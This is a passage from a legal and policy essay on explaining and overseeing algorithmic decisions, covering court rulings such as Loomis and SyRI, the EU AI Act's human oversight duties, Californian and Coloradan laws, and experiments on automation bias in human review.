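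The court relied on several safeguards. The authority must disclose that it used an algorithm and, on request, describe the algorithm's main characteristics. If secrecy prevents this, the authority cannot base the decision on the algorithm alone. If the person appeals to the authority, it must reconsider the decision without relying on the algorithm alone. The controller must also understand the system well enough to explain to the person, intelligibly and in detail, how it worked in their case. The court concluded that an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the controller's control and approval cannot be the sole basis of an individual administrative decision.

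In France, a decision based solely on an algorithm is lawful only if the authority can explain it. An authority can avoid this condition by having an official decide with the help of a score. The condition also does not exclude every learned model. A model that no longer changes would pass the self-revision test, but a neural network might still fail the requirement of a detailed explanation.

Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, went further in two 2019 judgments on the education ministry's use of algorithms. In April it considered a complaint from teachers in a national recruitment round that an algorithm had posted them far from home while giving lower-ranked colleagues better posts. The court welcomed automation for large, repetitive procedures but treated the algorithm as a general administrative rule in mathematical form. People must therefore be able to find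 out who wrote it and how, what priorities it follows and what data it uses, and judges must be able to review whether it is reasonable.

The December judgment concerned an algorithm for transferring teachers. Carloni's *I principi della legalità algoritmica* groups the judgment's principles under transparency, non-exclusivity and non-discrimination. People must be able to find out that an algorithm is used and understand how it works, a human must be able to check, confirm or reject its result, and the authority must prevent discriminatory effects. The court gave no weight to software companies' confidentiality claims, because a company that supplies tools for exercising public power accepts the transparency that comes with it. Northpointe's confidentiality claim would probably have failed on this reasoning. In 2023 Italy wrote similar principles into its public procurement code.

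If the algorithm is a legal rule, explaining it also shows which standard the authority applied, and a court can decide whether that standard was lawful. This works well for hand-written sorting rules like those for the teachers. It is harder with a learned model, because people may see all its weights and still not find a rule they can assess.

The District Court of The Hague struck down the SyRI legislation in February 2020, after civil rights groups, a trade union and two individuals sued the Dutch state. The legislation allowed public bodies to combine seventeen categories of data, including tax, housing and benefits records, and compare them with a risk model. The state kept the model and its indicators secret so that people could not adapt their behaviour, and it did not have to inform the people whose data it processed.

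The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. However, the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires a fair balance between the benefits of such technology and its intrusion on privacy. The legislation failed this test because, without access to the model and the indicators, neither the people concerned nor the court could verify how SyRI worked or whether it discriminated in the poor neighbourhoods where the state had used it.

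| | Loomis | French ruling | Italian rulings | SyRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the court examined | One sentence | A bill, before it became law | The ministry's postings and transfers | Legislation already in force |
| Explanation required | Inputs and scores, but not weights | How the system worked in the person's case | The whole algorithm, in understandable form | Enough for people and courts to verify the system |
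| Justification required | Independent factors that support the sentence | Rules and criteria defined in advance | A reasonable, non-discriminatory rule and human control | A fair balance between benefit and intrusion |
| Effect of secrecy | A warning to the judge | No decision on the algorithm alone | Companies cannot rely on it | The legislation failed |

Much of the difference comes from what each court examined. The Wisconsin justices asked whether one sentence had enough support, which other evidence could provide. The Hague court examined the power to search people's data, and evidence that an inspector found later could not justify that search. An American court might have been less lenient toward COMPAS if Loomis had challenged the state's decision to adopt the program.

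### Justification in credit law

Banks do not owe their customers the public-law duty to give reasons, but Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that EU credit law should require something similar. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone arrives at a result) and the context of justification (the reasons that support it). Intuition or bias may influence a judge, but the judgment must rest on law and evidence. In Górski's view, explanation software describes only how the system arrived at its result.

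He argues that technical explanations arose to meet developers' needs, while consumers need knowledge they can act on, which neither raw technical output nor a bare notice that AI was involved gives them. He therefore reads the right to an explanation in Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive as including a justification, which would set out the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and the argument connecting them to the refusal. He compares a bank that buys a score with a Polish court that appoints an expert. The court may usually follow the expert, but it cannot merely state in its judgment that the expert decided.

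These premises show that borrowers need clearer and more useful information, but not that it must include legal reasons. Telling a borrower that €700 more monthly income would have secured the loan gives them something to act on without justifying the refusal. Górski also relies on the wording of Article 18(8), which requires lenders to explain the "significance" and "effects" of the processing as well as its logic. However, those words concern how the processing influenced the decision, not whether the decision was lawful.

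Article 18(3), which Górski also cites, better supports his conclusion. It requires lenders to assess creditworthiness using relevant and accurate information on income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and this information must be necessary and proportionate. A borrower who loses points for having moved recently can ask how an address is a financial circumstance. An attribution method could show how many points she lost, but only a justification would answer her question. Lenders are generally free to turn down customers, so their justification can be shorter than a public authority's. They would have to show that they used permitted data and followed their own lending rules, but they would not need a statutory ground for each refusal.

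Górski suggests that a language model could turn the output of explanation software into a justification, with a layer of logical rules to reduce false statements. Galetta and Hofmann's warning about reconstructed reasons applies here, because a persuasive letter from a bank does not prove that the bank acted on the reasons it gives. A regulator would still need the technical explanation to check the letter.

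### The double-standard objection

Górski concedes that nobody expects a judge to disclose which neurons fired during a case. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) use this point to argue against strict demands for explainable AI. They cite evidence that human decisions are often opaque, sometimes even to the people who make them. We still accept a person's account if it gives reasons in terms of beliefs and goals, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls explanation from the "intentional stance". If such reasons are enough to justify human decisions, Zerilli and colleagues argue, algorithms should not have to reveal their inner structure either. A caseworker who writes "I refused because the applicant's rent was too low to qualify" has given the right kind of reason, and software should aim to give the same kind.

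Esposito (2021), in *Transparency versus explanation*, reaches a similar conclusion from the sociology of communication. People explain their decisions by reformulating them for a particular listener, usually afterwards, and she argues that machines can do the same without exposing their operations. She worries that algorithmic explanations may be too extensive and too precise for law. Lawyers argue over ambiguous reasons, and exact ones leave less room to interpret and contest a decision. Her concern is plausible for a judge's assessment of someone's character but less so for a benefit limit, where the claimant needs the exact number of days.

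One argument for treating human reasons differently from software-generated ones is that giving reasons can change a human decision. A judge who cannot write a convincing judgment may reconsider the result, whereas software that composes reasons after producing an output does not change that output. The argument holds only if writing reasons changes human decisions often enough to matter, which is an empirical question. Officials can also rationalise a choice they have already made, and in that case their reasons are no better than the software's.

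Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022) answered Zerilli and colleagues in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, identifying two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people. In law, the scale of automated errors is a further reason for a higher standard. Chesterman goes further, suggesting that because process matters, machines should perhaps not make some decisions at all.

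The objection is convincing for letters to affected people, most of whom need reasons they can dispute and would gain little from a model's weights. It is much weaker against inspection by courts and regulators, who can test software in ways they cannot test a human decider. An expert with access to COMPAS, for example, could have rerun Loomis's answers with only the sex changed, which would have shown how much sex affected his scores.

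## What human oversight requires

A test that exposes a fault in a program like COMPAS helps only if someone with power over the program's use acts on it. EU law divides that power among several roles. Under Article 22(3) of the GDPR, a reviewer reconsiders an individual decision at the request of the person affected. Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to design the system so that an overseer can monitor it while it runs and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to appoint overseers who are competent, trained and able to act.

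An employer can satisfy one of these articles and breach another. It may carefully reread every disputed application without anyone checking whether its hiring tool ranks women low, or monitor the tool closely without giving rejected applicants anyone to write to.

### The reviewer of a single decision

When a controller relies on the contract or consent exception, Article 22(3) guarantees human intervention "on the part of the controller", so the reviewer belongs to the organisation that made the decision and need not be independent of it. Under the Working Party's guidelines, the reviewer needs much the same authority and care as someone whose involvement in a decision counts as meaningful, and must also consider any new information provided by the person affected by the decision.

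Suppose a filter rejects an applicant because of a two-year gap in her CV, and she replies that she was caring for a sick parent. Running the CV through the filter again would produce the same rejection, so it would not count as a review. The reviewer has to read her application together with her explanation and be free to reinstate her. The GDPR gives the employer a month to respond, or up to three in complex cases. The employer may have filled the post by then, and Article 22(3) does not say whether it must reopen the selection.

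### Five abilities of the overseer

Article 14, whose July 2026 wording appears on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Article 14(4) lists five things overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

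Under point (a), overseers must properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and be able to monitor it for anomalies. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have required them to "fully" understand the system, which nobody could do with a large learned model. An overseer of a hiring tool might know from the instructions that the tool ranks people with career breaks less reliably, and notice that nobody with a break has reached the last ten shortlists. A screen that shows one CV at a time would hide this pattern, so the provider probably has to offer some view of results across applicants.

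Point (b) requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output, particularly when it makes recommendations. This is a modest demand, because a provider could claim to meet it with an on-screen warning even if the warning doesn't change what recruiters do.

They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, under point (c). If a tool gives an applicant 72 out of 100, a recruiter may take this for a 72% chance of doing the job well, when the score only measures how closely the wording of the CV resembles the job advertisement. The provider can correct that mistake with one sentence, but explaining why the model found the resemblance is much harder. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, points to a passage in the SyRI judgment, taken from an advisory opinion, according to which people who work with self-learning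 software do not know what led it to find a connection. Point (c) refers to the interpretation tools "available", so the standard may be lower where good tools do not exist.

Point (d) gives overseers the ability to disregard, override or reverse an output, or not to use the system at all, "in any particular situation". A system can have an override function but be designed so that overseers cannot use it in time. If a hiring tool emails rejections as soon as it has scored the applications, a recruiter has little chance to reverse a decision before the applicant hears of it. A delay of a few days between scoring and sending would give the recruiter time to intervene.

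Finally, point (e) requires a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. This wording suits physical machinery better than software that ranks people. For a hiring tool, the safe state presumably means that the remaining applications wait for a human reader rather than lapse. Recital 73, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, adds that systems should, where appropriate, have operational constraints that they cannot override.

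### Two people for biometric identification

Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Elsewhere the Act lets an overseer supervise a system without approving each result.

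The requirement to verify matches separately makes it less likely that both checkers will confirm a false one. If each wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one in a hundred. If the second checker sees the first one's answer and tends to agree with it, the rate moves back towards one in ten. Recital 73 allows the person operating the system to be one of the two and suggests that automatically logging each verification may be sufficient. Such a log would show that both people confirmed the match, but not that they worked independently.

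The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match can do the most harm in these fields, and legislators could exempt much of public authorities' use of the technology. When police search recorded footage, Article 26(10) still forbids them to take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output.

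### What the organisation must do

A well-designed system is of little use if the recruiter assigned to oversee it has no time to do so. Article 26(2), in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority.

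The Act does not define competence or support. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, which prevents an authority from prescribing a fixed number of staff but also makes a breach hard to identify. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, companies often point to an organisational chart and assume it proves oversight. A chart shows who holds the post, but training records, the hours set aside for oversight and a log of overridden results would be better evidence of whether that person can do the job.

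### What people oversee, when, and who they are

In *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, Lena Enqvist (2023) examined what the draft Act required people to oversee, when, and who had to do it. The final text still specifies these requirements only in part.

Article 14 refers to both the system's operation and its individual outputs. An overseer who checks monthly statistics oversees the operation but will miss a single absurd rejection, while one who samples files may catch that rejection but miss a pattern. Apart from biometric identification, the Act does not require anyone to look at every output and sets no minimum sample size. Oversight measures only have to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

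The Act requires oversight of systems "during the period in which they are in use". This can include the moment before a result takes effect, but the Act does not explicitly require a check at that point. A monthly check of a hiring tool might prevent the next unfair shortlist, but it would not help the 950 applicants whom the tool had already ranked too low for anyone to read. To serve the aim of preventing harm, a provider should therefore make some checks possible before the employer sends rejections.

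Under the EU AI Act, the provider identifies the oversight measures (Article 14) and the deployer selects the people who oversee the system (Article 26). Neither article requires the overseer to be independent of the department that benefits from the system. A recruitment manager whose bonus depends on filling posts quickly could therefore oversee a tool that speeds up hiring, and would have the authority to stop it but a financial reason not to.

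It is also unclear how to test whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes a range from simple checklists to resource-intensive studies of how well oversight works. For the hiring tool, a checklist could confirm that a stop button exists and that recruiters attended a course. A study could insert twenty strong applications with wrongly low scores and count how many the recruiters rescue. Only the study would measure whether the tool is overseen "effectively", as Article 14(1) requires, but few small employers could afford one, and the Act does not specify how many rescued applications would be enough.

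### Guidelines and standards

The European Commission has not yet issued guidance on these questions. In May 2026 it published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026), which were due by 2 February. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) explains that the draft covers only whether a system is high-risk. Guidance on the duties themselves is to follow.

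The European Commission's draft guidelines state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* gives the example of a tool that ranks applicants, which remains high-risk even if a manager signs off on the final hire. Better human review can therefore take an employer outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but not outside the high-risk rules.

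European standards are further along, though unfinished. CEN and CENELEC, the main European standards bodies, are writing them for the Act, and a provider that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal will be presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229:2025* (2025), a catalogue entry by the Serbian standards institute, records their first plan for a single document on logging, transparency and human oversight. They later split it, and CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft of Part 1, covers only logging. Human oversight became Part 3, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards institute, lists an English draft dated September 2026.

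A draft standard creates no presumption of conformity. Even the finished standard may help employers less than software companies, since it is mainly intended for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service. It could specify what a hiring tool's provider should show on the recruiter's screen, but it is less likely to settle how many applications a recruiter can responsibly oversee in a day.

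### Human review in California and Colorado

The duties that California's privacy regulations impose on automated decisions do not apply if the recruiter meets all three conditions described earlier: interpreting the output, weighing it with other information and having the authority to change the decision.

A business that fails a condition must give notice before using the tool, explain on request how the tool worked in the applicant's case, and offer a way to opt out. It need not offer an opt-out if the applicant can appeal to a qualified human reviewer, or if the tool is a hiring tool that assesses only the ability to do the job and does not unlawfully discriminate.

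Colorado instead gives people a right to human review after an adverse outcome. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), they can ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration" if an automated system materially influenced that outcome. The reviewer must be trained in such reviews, have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and consider the relevant primary evidence available, which for a job applicant would normally include the CV. The reviewer must also know the main factors behind the output and must not "default to the system output".

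The last condition demands more than Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act, because it covers the reviewer's conduct as well as their awareness of the tendency to over-rely on the tool. A breach would be hard to prove, because a record of constant agreement with the tool is as ambiguous here as under the GDPR.

Colorado weakens the right by granting it only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a limit that Article 22(3) of the GDPR does not contain. The act's definitions do not explain the phrase, although the attorney general must adopt rules on this part of the act by 1 January 2027. An employer that rejected 950 people would have to reread only the files of those who asked. At ten minutes a file, twenty requests would take three hours and twenty minutes, which few employers could call unreasonable. A small company that received hundreds of requests at once would have a stronger argument that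 rereading the files was not commercially reasonable.

### California's law on discipline and dismissal

California added a separate rule for employees on 30 September 2026, when the governor signed Senate Bill 947. Its sponsor had presented it as the first law of its kind in the United States (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, 2026). The statute takes effect on 1 July 2027 and forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). If they rely on it "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision. If that person cannot do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output, though it could still dismiss the employee on other evidence.

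The main weakness is that the reviewer may corroborate an output with the data that produced it, as well as with other material such as witness interviews or personnel files. Suppose a warehouse system scores a worker as slow because her scanner failed to register a third of her parcels. A manager who checks the score against the scanner's records will find that they match. An earlier version of the bill, summarised in an analysis for the California Legislature, would have required an "independent investigation", which might have led the manager to ask her about the scanner.

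Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that the legislature also narrowed the bill by removing workers' right to sue, dropping account deactivation from the decisions covered, and replacing a copy of the worker's last twelve months of data with a description of the data used. The law does not require training for the person who corroborates.

Once someone has shown that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must show either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. When announcing the decision, the employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a human reviewed the result. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which may do little to deter a large employer.

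### One hiring tool under each law

Suppose an employer recruits in Munich, Denver and Los Angeles. In each city, its tool ranks a thousand applicants and a recruiter reads only the top fifty applications. The table assumes that each law covers the employer and that the tool is a high-risk system under the AI Act.

| Law | What the employer must do | From |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | If an unread applicant asks, have someone with authority reconsider the application and hear the applicant's view | Already applies |
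| AI Act, Article 14 | Nothing directly, unless the employer is also the provider and must design the tool for the five abilities | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Appoint competent overseers with authority and support; follow the instructions; monitor the tool and suspend it if it presents a risk; keep logs under its control for at least six months; tell applicants about the tool | 2 December 2027, but for tools already on the market only after a significant redesign |
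| California privacy regulations | Have a qualified person consider every applicant, or give notice, explanations on request and an opt-out unless an exception applies | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Give notice before use; describe the tool's role within 30 days of a rejection; on request, explain how to correct data and offer human review as far as commercially reasonable; keep records for three years | 1 January 2027, subject to the delays described earlier |
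| California Senate Bill 947 | Nothing for applicants; corroborate and give notice if it later relies primarily on such a tool to discipline or dismiss staff | 1 July 2027 |

The employer could use one trained reviewer for complaints from Munich and Denver, because a review that meets Colorado's definition would probably satisfy Article 22(3) too. In Munich, the employer would still need someone to oversee the tool as a whole. Germany could also require more, because Article 2(11) of the Act, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, lets EU countries set rules more favourable to workers.

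### When the tool is a large language model

Many recruitment products now send CVs to another developer's large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text that can perform many tasks. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) turns the Act's requirements for such products into a checklist, developed with compliance staff and developers at a bank. In the process the paper describes, software extracts information from the CV, converts it into numbers, scores the applicant against the job description and draws up a shortlist for recruiters.

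The software company is the provider of the finished product and is responsible for its compliance, even if the model's developer does not tell it how the model was trained or where it fails. Punzi and colleagues warn that these gaps in information can pass down the supply chain and make it hard for the employer to maintain meaningful oversight. Article 25(4) of the Act, in the version on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. An employer can ask to see what that agreement covers before buying the tool.

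Data Protection Report notes that an employer that creates its own AI agent to sift CVs can become a provider. Under Article 25(1)(c), this happens when it changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that the system becomes high-risk. The employer must then meet Article 14 and the other design and documentation duties itself. The developer of the original system must help, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn the system into a high-risk one. In that case the employer still has the provider's duties but has no right to the documents it needs to fulfil them.

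If the developer has not consistently excluded high-risk uses, the draft guidelines treat the general-purpose system itself as high-risk, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*. The developer would then be the provider and the employer a deployer. Developers thus have a strong reason to prohibit use in hiring in their terms, which shifts the provider's duties to employers that ignore the prohibition. A recruiter who pastes a few CVs into a chat window has less clearly changed the system's purpose than someone who builds an agent for hiring.

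Colorado exempts chat systems only if nobody configures or intends them for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids that use. A recruiter who asks one to score applicants loses the exemption. Tools used solely to summarise information for human review are also exempt. A recruiter in Denver could read generated summaries of applications without triggering the right to human review, even if a summary left out an applicant's main qualification. In Munich, the same tool would be analysing job applications, which Annex III of the EU AI Act lists as a high-risk use. If it profiled the applicants, it could not be exempted from the high-risk rules as a merely preparatory tool.

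## Whether people can oversee automated systems

Rules on human review and oversight assume that a person will notice and correct a system's errors more often than they override its correct results. If the assumption is false, an employer can train its recruiters, give them authority over the hiring tool and install a stop button, and still choose worse applicants than the tool would have chosen alone. Researchers have tested the assumption in hundreds of experiments since 2020, and the results depend heavily on whether the person or the software is better at the task.

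### What a reviewer has to achieve

Suppose a welfare agency's software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 500 of them wrong. A caseworker reviews them all, corrects 40% of the wrong decisions and mistakenly overrides 5% of the 9,500 correct ones. The review fixes 200 errors but adds 475, so the total rises from 500 to 775.

This caseworker is not especially careless. The review does harm because there are 19 correct decisions for every wrong one, so a low rate of mistakes on the correct ones adds more errors than a fair rate of detection removes. Let e be the software's error rate, h the reviewer's hit rate (the share of errors they catch) and f their false-alarm rate (the share of correct decisions they wrongly override). Review reduces errors only if

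h × e > f × (1 − e), or equivalently h ÷ f > (1 − e) ÷ e.

With e = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19, so the hit rate must be more than 19 times the false-alarm rate. The caseworker's hit rate is only 8 times as high. To break even, the caseworker would have to catch 95% of the errors at the same false-alarm rate, or lower the false-alarm rate to about 2% while still catching 40% of the errors.

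The table keeps the caseworker's two rates the same and changes the circumstances.

| Situation | Errors before review | Fixed | Spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software wrong in 5% of cases | 500 | 200 | 475 | 775 |
| Software wrong in 1% of cases | 100 | 40 | 495 | 555 |
| Software wrong in 20% of cases | 2,000 | 800 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Software wrong in 5% of cases, but the caseworker sees only 1,000 doubtful ones, which contain 300 of the errors | 500 | 120 | 35 | 415 |
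| Software wrong in 5% of cases, and a second, equally good caseworker must independently agree to each override | 500 | 80 | 24 | 444 |

This caseworker improves the results only if the software gets more than one decision in nine wrong, so the caseworker has to meet a higher standard as the software improves. The agency can lower that standard by sending the caseworker only doubtful cases, such as those near a cut-off, but people may also find these harder and do worse than the table assumes. A second opinion also helps if it is independent, as with the two checks on a biometric match.

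The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious. If each error the caseworker fixes would have deprived someone of their housing benefit, and each error they add gives the benefit to someone who is not entitled to it, the agency might count the first kind as five times as bad. The required ratio then falls from 19 to 3.8, and the review is worthwhile. If the agency instead counted the second kind as worse, the review would look even less worthwhile than it did with equal weights.

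Frequent changes by reviewers are also poor evidence of meaningful involvement. This caseworker changes 675 of the 10,000 decisions, but 475 of those changes are mistakes. The agency ends up with 775 errors, compared with 500 if the caseworker had approved everything.

### Experiments on people working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, is the largest early test of whether people and AI do better together. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. To compare results across tasks, the meta-analysis used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two groups' average results in standard deviations.

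People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Where the AI alone was better than people alone, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). Where people alone were better, the combination did better than either (g = 0.46). In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output, which is close to the arrangement intended by laws on human involvement.

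In one of the pooled studies, participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake and, in a separate task, identified birds in photographs. The AI was right 73% of the time in both tasks, so to improve on it, people needed a hit rate more than 73 ÷ 27 = 2.7 times their false-alarm rate. On the hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was below the AI's 73%. On the birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the software, but they did not test this.

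This is a problem for oversight rules, since agencies and employers often buy software because it predicts better than their staff do. However, the experiments varied widely, and many used short tasks with participants recruited online. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the supervision of AI, notes that the meta-analysis found no overall loss or gain among the studies from 2022 and 2023. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) objects that many experiments made it harder for participants to learn how to work with the AI.

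A caseworker who uses the same tool for years and hears which decisions turned out wrong might well do better. But many officials and lenders do not get such feedback. A bank, for example, never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.

The same team has since repeated this analysis for generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read the studies, and pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, people and AI together again did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). The team checked samples of only 30 papers at each automated step, so errors in the extracted figures may remain. The results also mix speed, accuracy and creative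 quality, and only accuracy bears directly on the caseworker's review.

The right comparison depends on what the agency could lawfully do instead. If it could let its software decide alone, it should ask whether adding a caseworker improves on the software. If the law rules out full automation, the alternative is a caseworker without software, and both meta-analyses suggest that the software helps. Suppose the agency's caseworkers, working alone, would get 1,200 of the 10,000 decisions wrong. The combination, with 775 errors, would then be better than caseworkers alone, even though it is worse than the software alone.

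### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias can lead reviewers to accept wrong output, which lowers their hit rate, the share of errors they catch. The opposite tendency, which researchers call algorithm aversion, can lead them to reject correct output, which raises their false-alarm rate.

Medical experiments have found automation bias. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. More experienced radiologists were also misled, though less often. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a trial in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with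 AI help. This is a share of their errors, so it does not show whether they made more errors overall.

Better software can make people check less carefully. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also reports a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed CVs with AI help. Those with the better AI examined the CVs less carefully and performed worse than those with a deliberately imperfect one. An employer that upgrades its hiring tool may therefore weaken its oversight without changing anything else. In the table, the reviewer's hit rate stays the same as the software improves, which may be too generous an assumption.

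People can reject good advice from automated systems more often than they follow bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample of 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, but both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public, but they were not similarly more willing to accept correct advice. These percentages appear to be shares of all trials, not just those with incorrect advice, so they also depend on how often the advice was wrong.

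Several conditions affect which failure occurs. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) cites earlier research that complex tasks and time pressure may increase reliance on software, while having to answer to others reduces automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that users' first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. It suggests giving users accurate expectations of a system's performance and making them think slowly and deliberately. An employer could encourage such thinking by having recruiters write down their own view of an applicant before they see the tool's ranking.

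### Officials who receive algorithmic advice

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green collected 41 documents on human oversight of public-sector algorithms, including laws, bills, official guidance, and manuals and court cases on American risk-assessment tools. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stress human discretion and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green concluded that research does not support any of the three approaches.

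Green argues that restrictions on solely automated decisions miss most of the disputed government systems, because a person already makes the final decision. Human discretion often does not help either. Police officers in London who checked matches from live facial recognition judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. Judges in several American jurisdictions, by contrast, often overrode software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, which increased detention. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

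Green then breaks "meaningful" oversight into three parts and finds problems with each. Reviewers need the power to override the system, but the judges had that power and used it badly. Reviewers should understand the system, but explanations can increase people's trust in recommendations even when they are wrong. In one experiment that Green cites, explanations raised trust even though they had no basis in how the software worked. Reviewers should also weigh all the relevant information, but automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

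The evidence on explanations has since become more mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations in their 2024 meta-analysis. In the 2026 meta-analysis, AI explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but the authors treat this as a hypothesis because studies that use explanations may differ from the rest in other ways.

Green's reading of the judges' behaviour is also open to question. The software estimated risks such as rearrest, but judges must consider other matters too, so detaining someone against the software's advice is not automatically an error. Treating defendants with the same score differently is much harder to defend, unless the judges had lawful reasons that the score left out.

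The clearest counterexample comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a tool scores reports of child neglect to help staff decide which families to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Green acknowledges that the staff overrode many of the errors. They had information from the calls that the score did not capture, and a recruiter who sees only a ranking would not have that kind of information.

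Green's second objection, which applies however well people perform, is that oversight rules make governments and the public feel safe about using a system that they should perhaps reject altogether. Green cites the Loomis ruling, which let judges use COMPAS at their discretion despite the court's doubts about it. Green argues that if the scores do not change sentences, there is no reason to use them, and if they do, the judge's discretion does not fix the faults that worried the court. A possible answer is that a judge could use a score to decide which files need more thought without letting it determine the sentence, but the court had no evidence that judges can separate these uses.

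### The MABA-MABA trap

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) explains why legislators keep mistakenly assuming that adding a person to an automated system will combine the strengths of both. The assumption comes from accepting a "MABA-MABA" list ("men are better at, machines are better at"), which engineers once used to divide work between people and machines. In such a list, machines are fast and consistent, while people are flexible and understand context.

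Expecting people and machines to combine their strengths has been called a trap, because they change each other's performance. The result may combine their weaknesses, with slow people holding up a fast system and its speed leaving them no time to think about context. Automation also gives people tasks that suit them badly, such as staying alert for hours in case something goes wrong, and it erodes the skills they need when something does.

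One of their examples is the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain with another ship, which killed ten sailors. The captain had put an unreliable new navigation system into manual mode, without knowing that this removed some of its safeguards. Steering control then passed to a different station on the bridge. The display showed which station had control, but in letters so small that neither helmsman noticed, so although both could steer the ship, neither knew who was doing so.

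The trap shows that adding a person does not guarantee an improvement, but people may still improve some systems. Crootof and colleagues also describe MIDAS, software that Michigan used to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud and to take money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit found that 93% of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but when 93% of decisions are wrong, a reviewer can reduce errors even with a hit rate far below their false-alarm rate. Switching the software off would have helped claimants more, which supports Green's point that review can distract from the question of whether to use a system at all.

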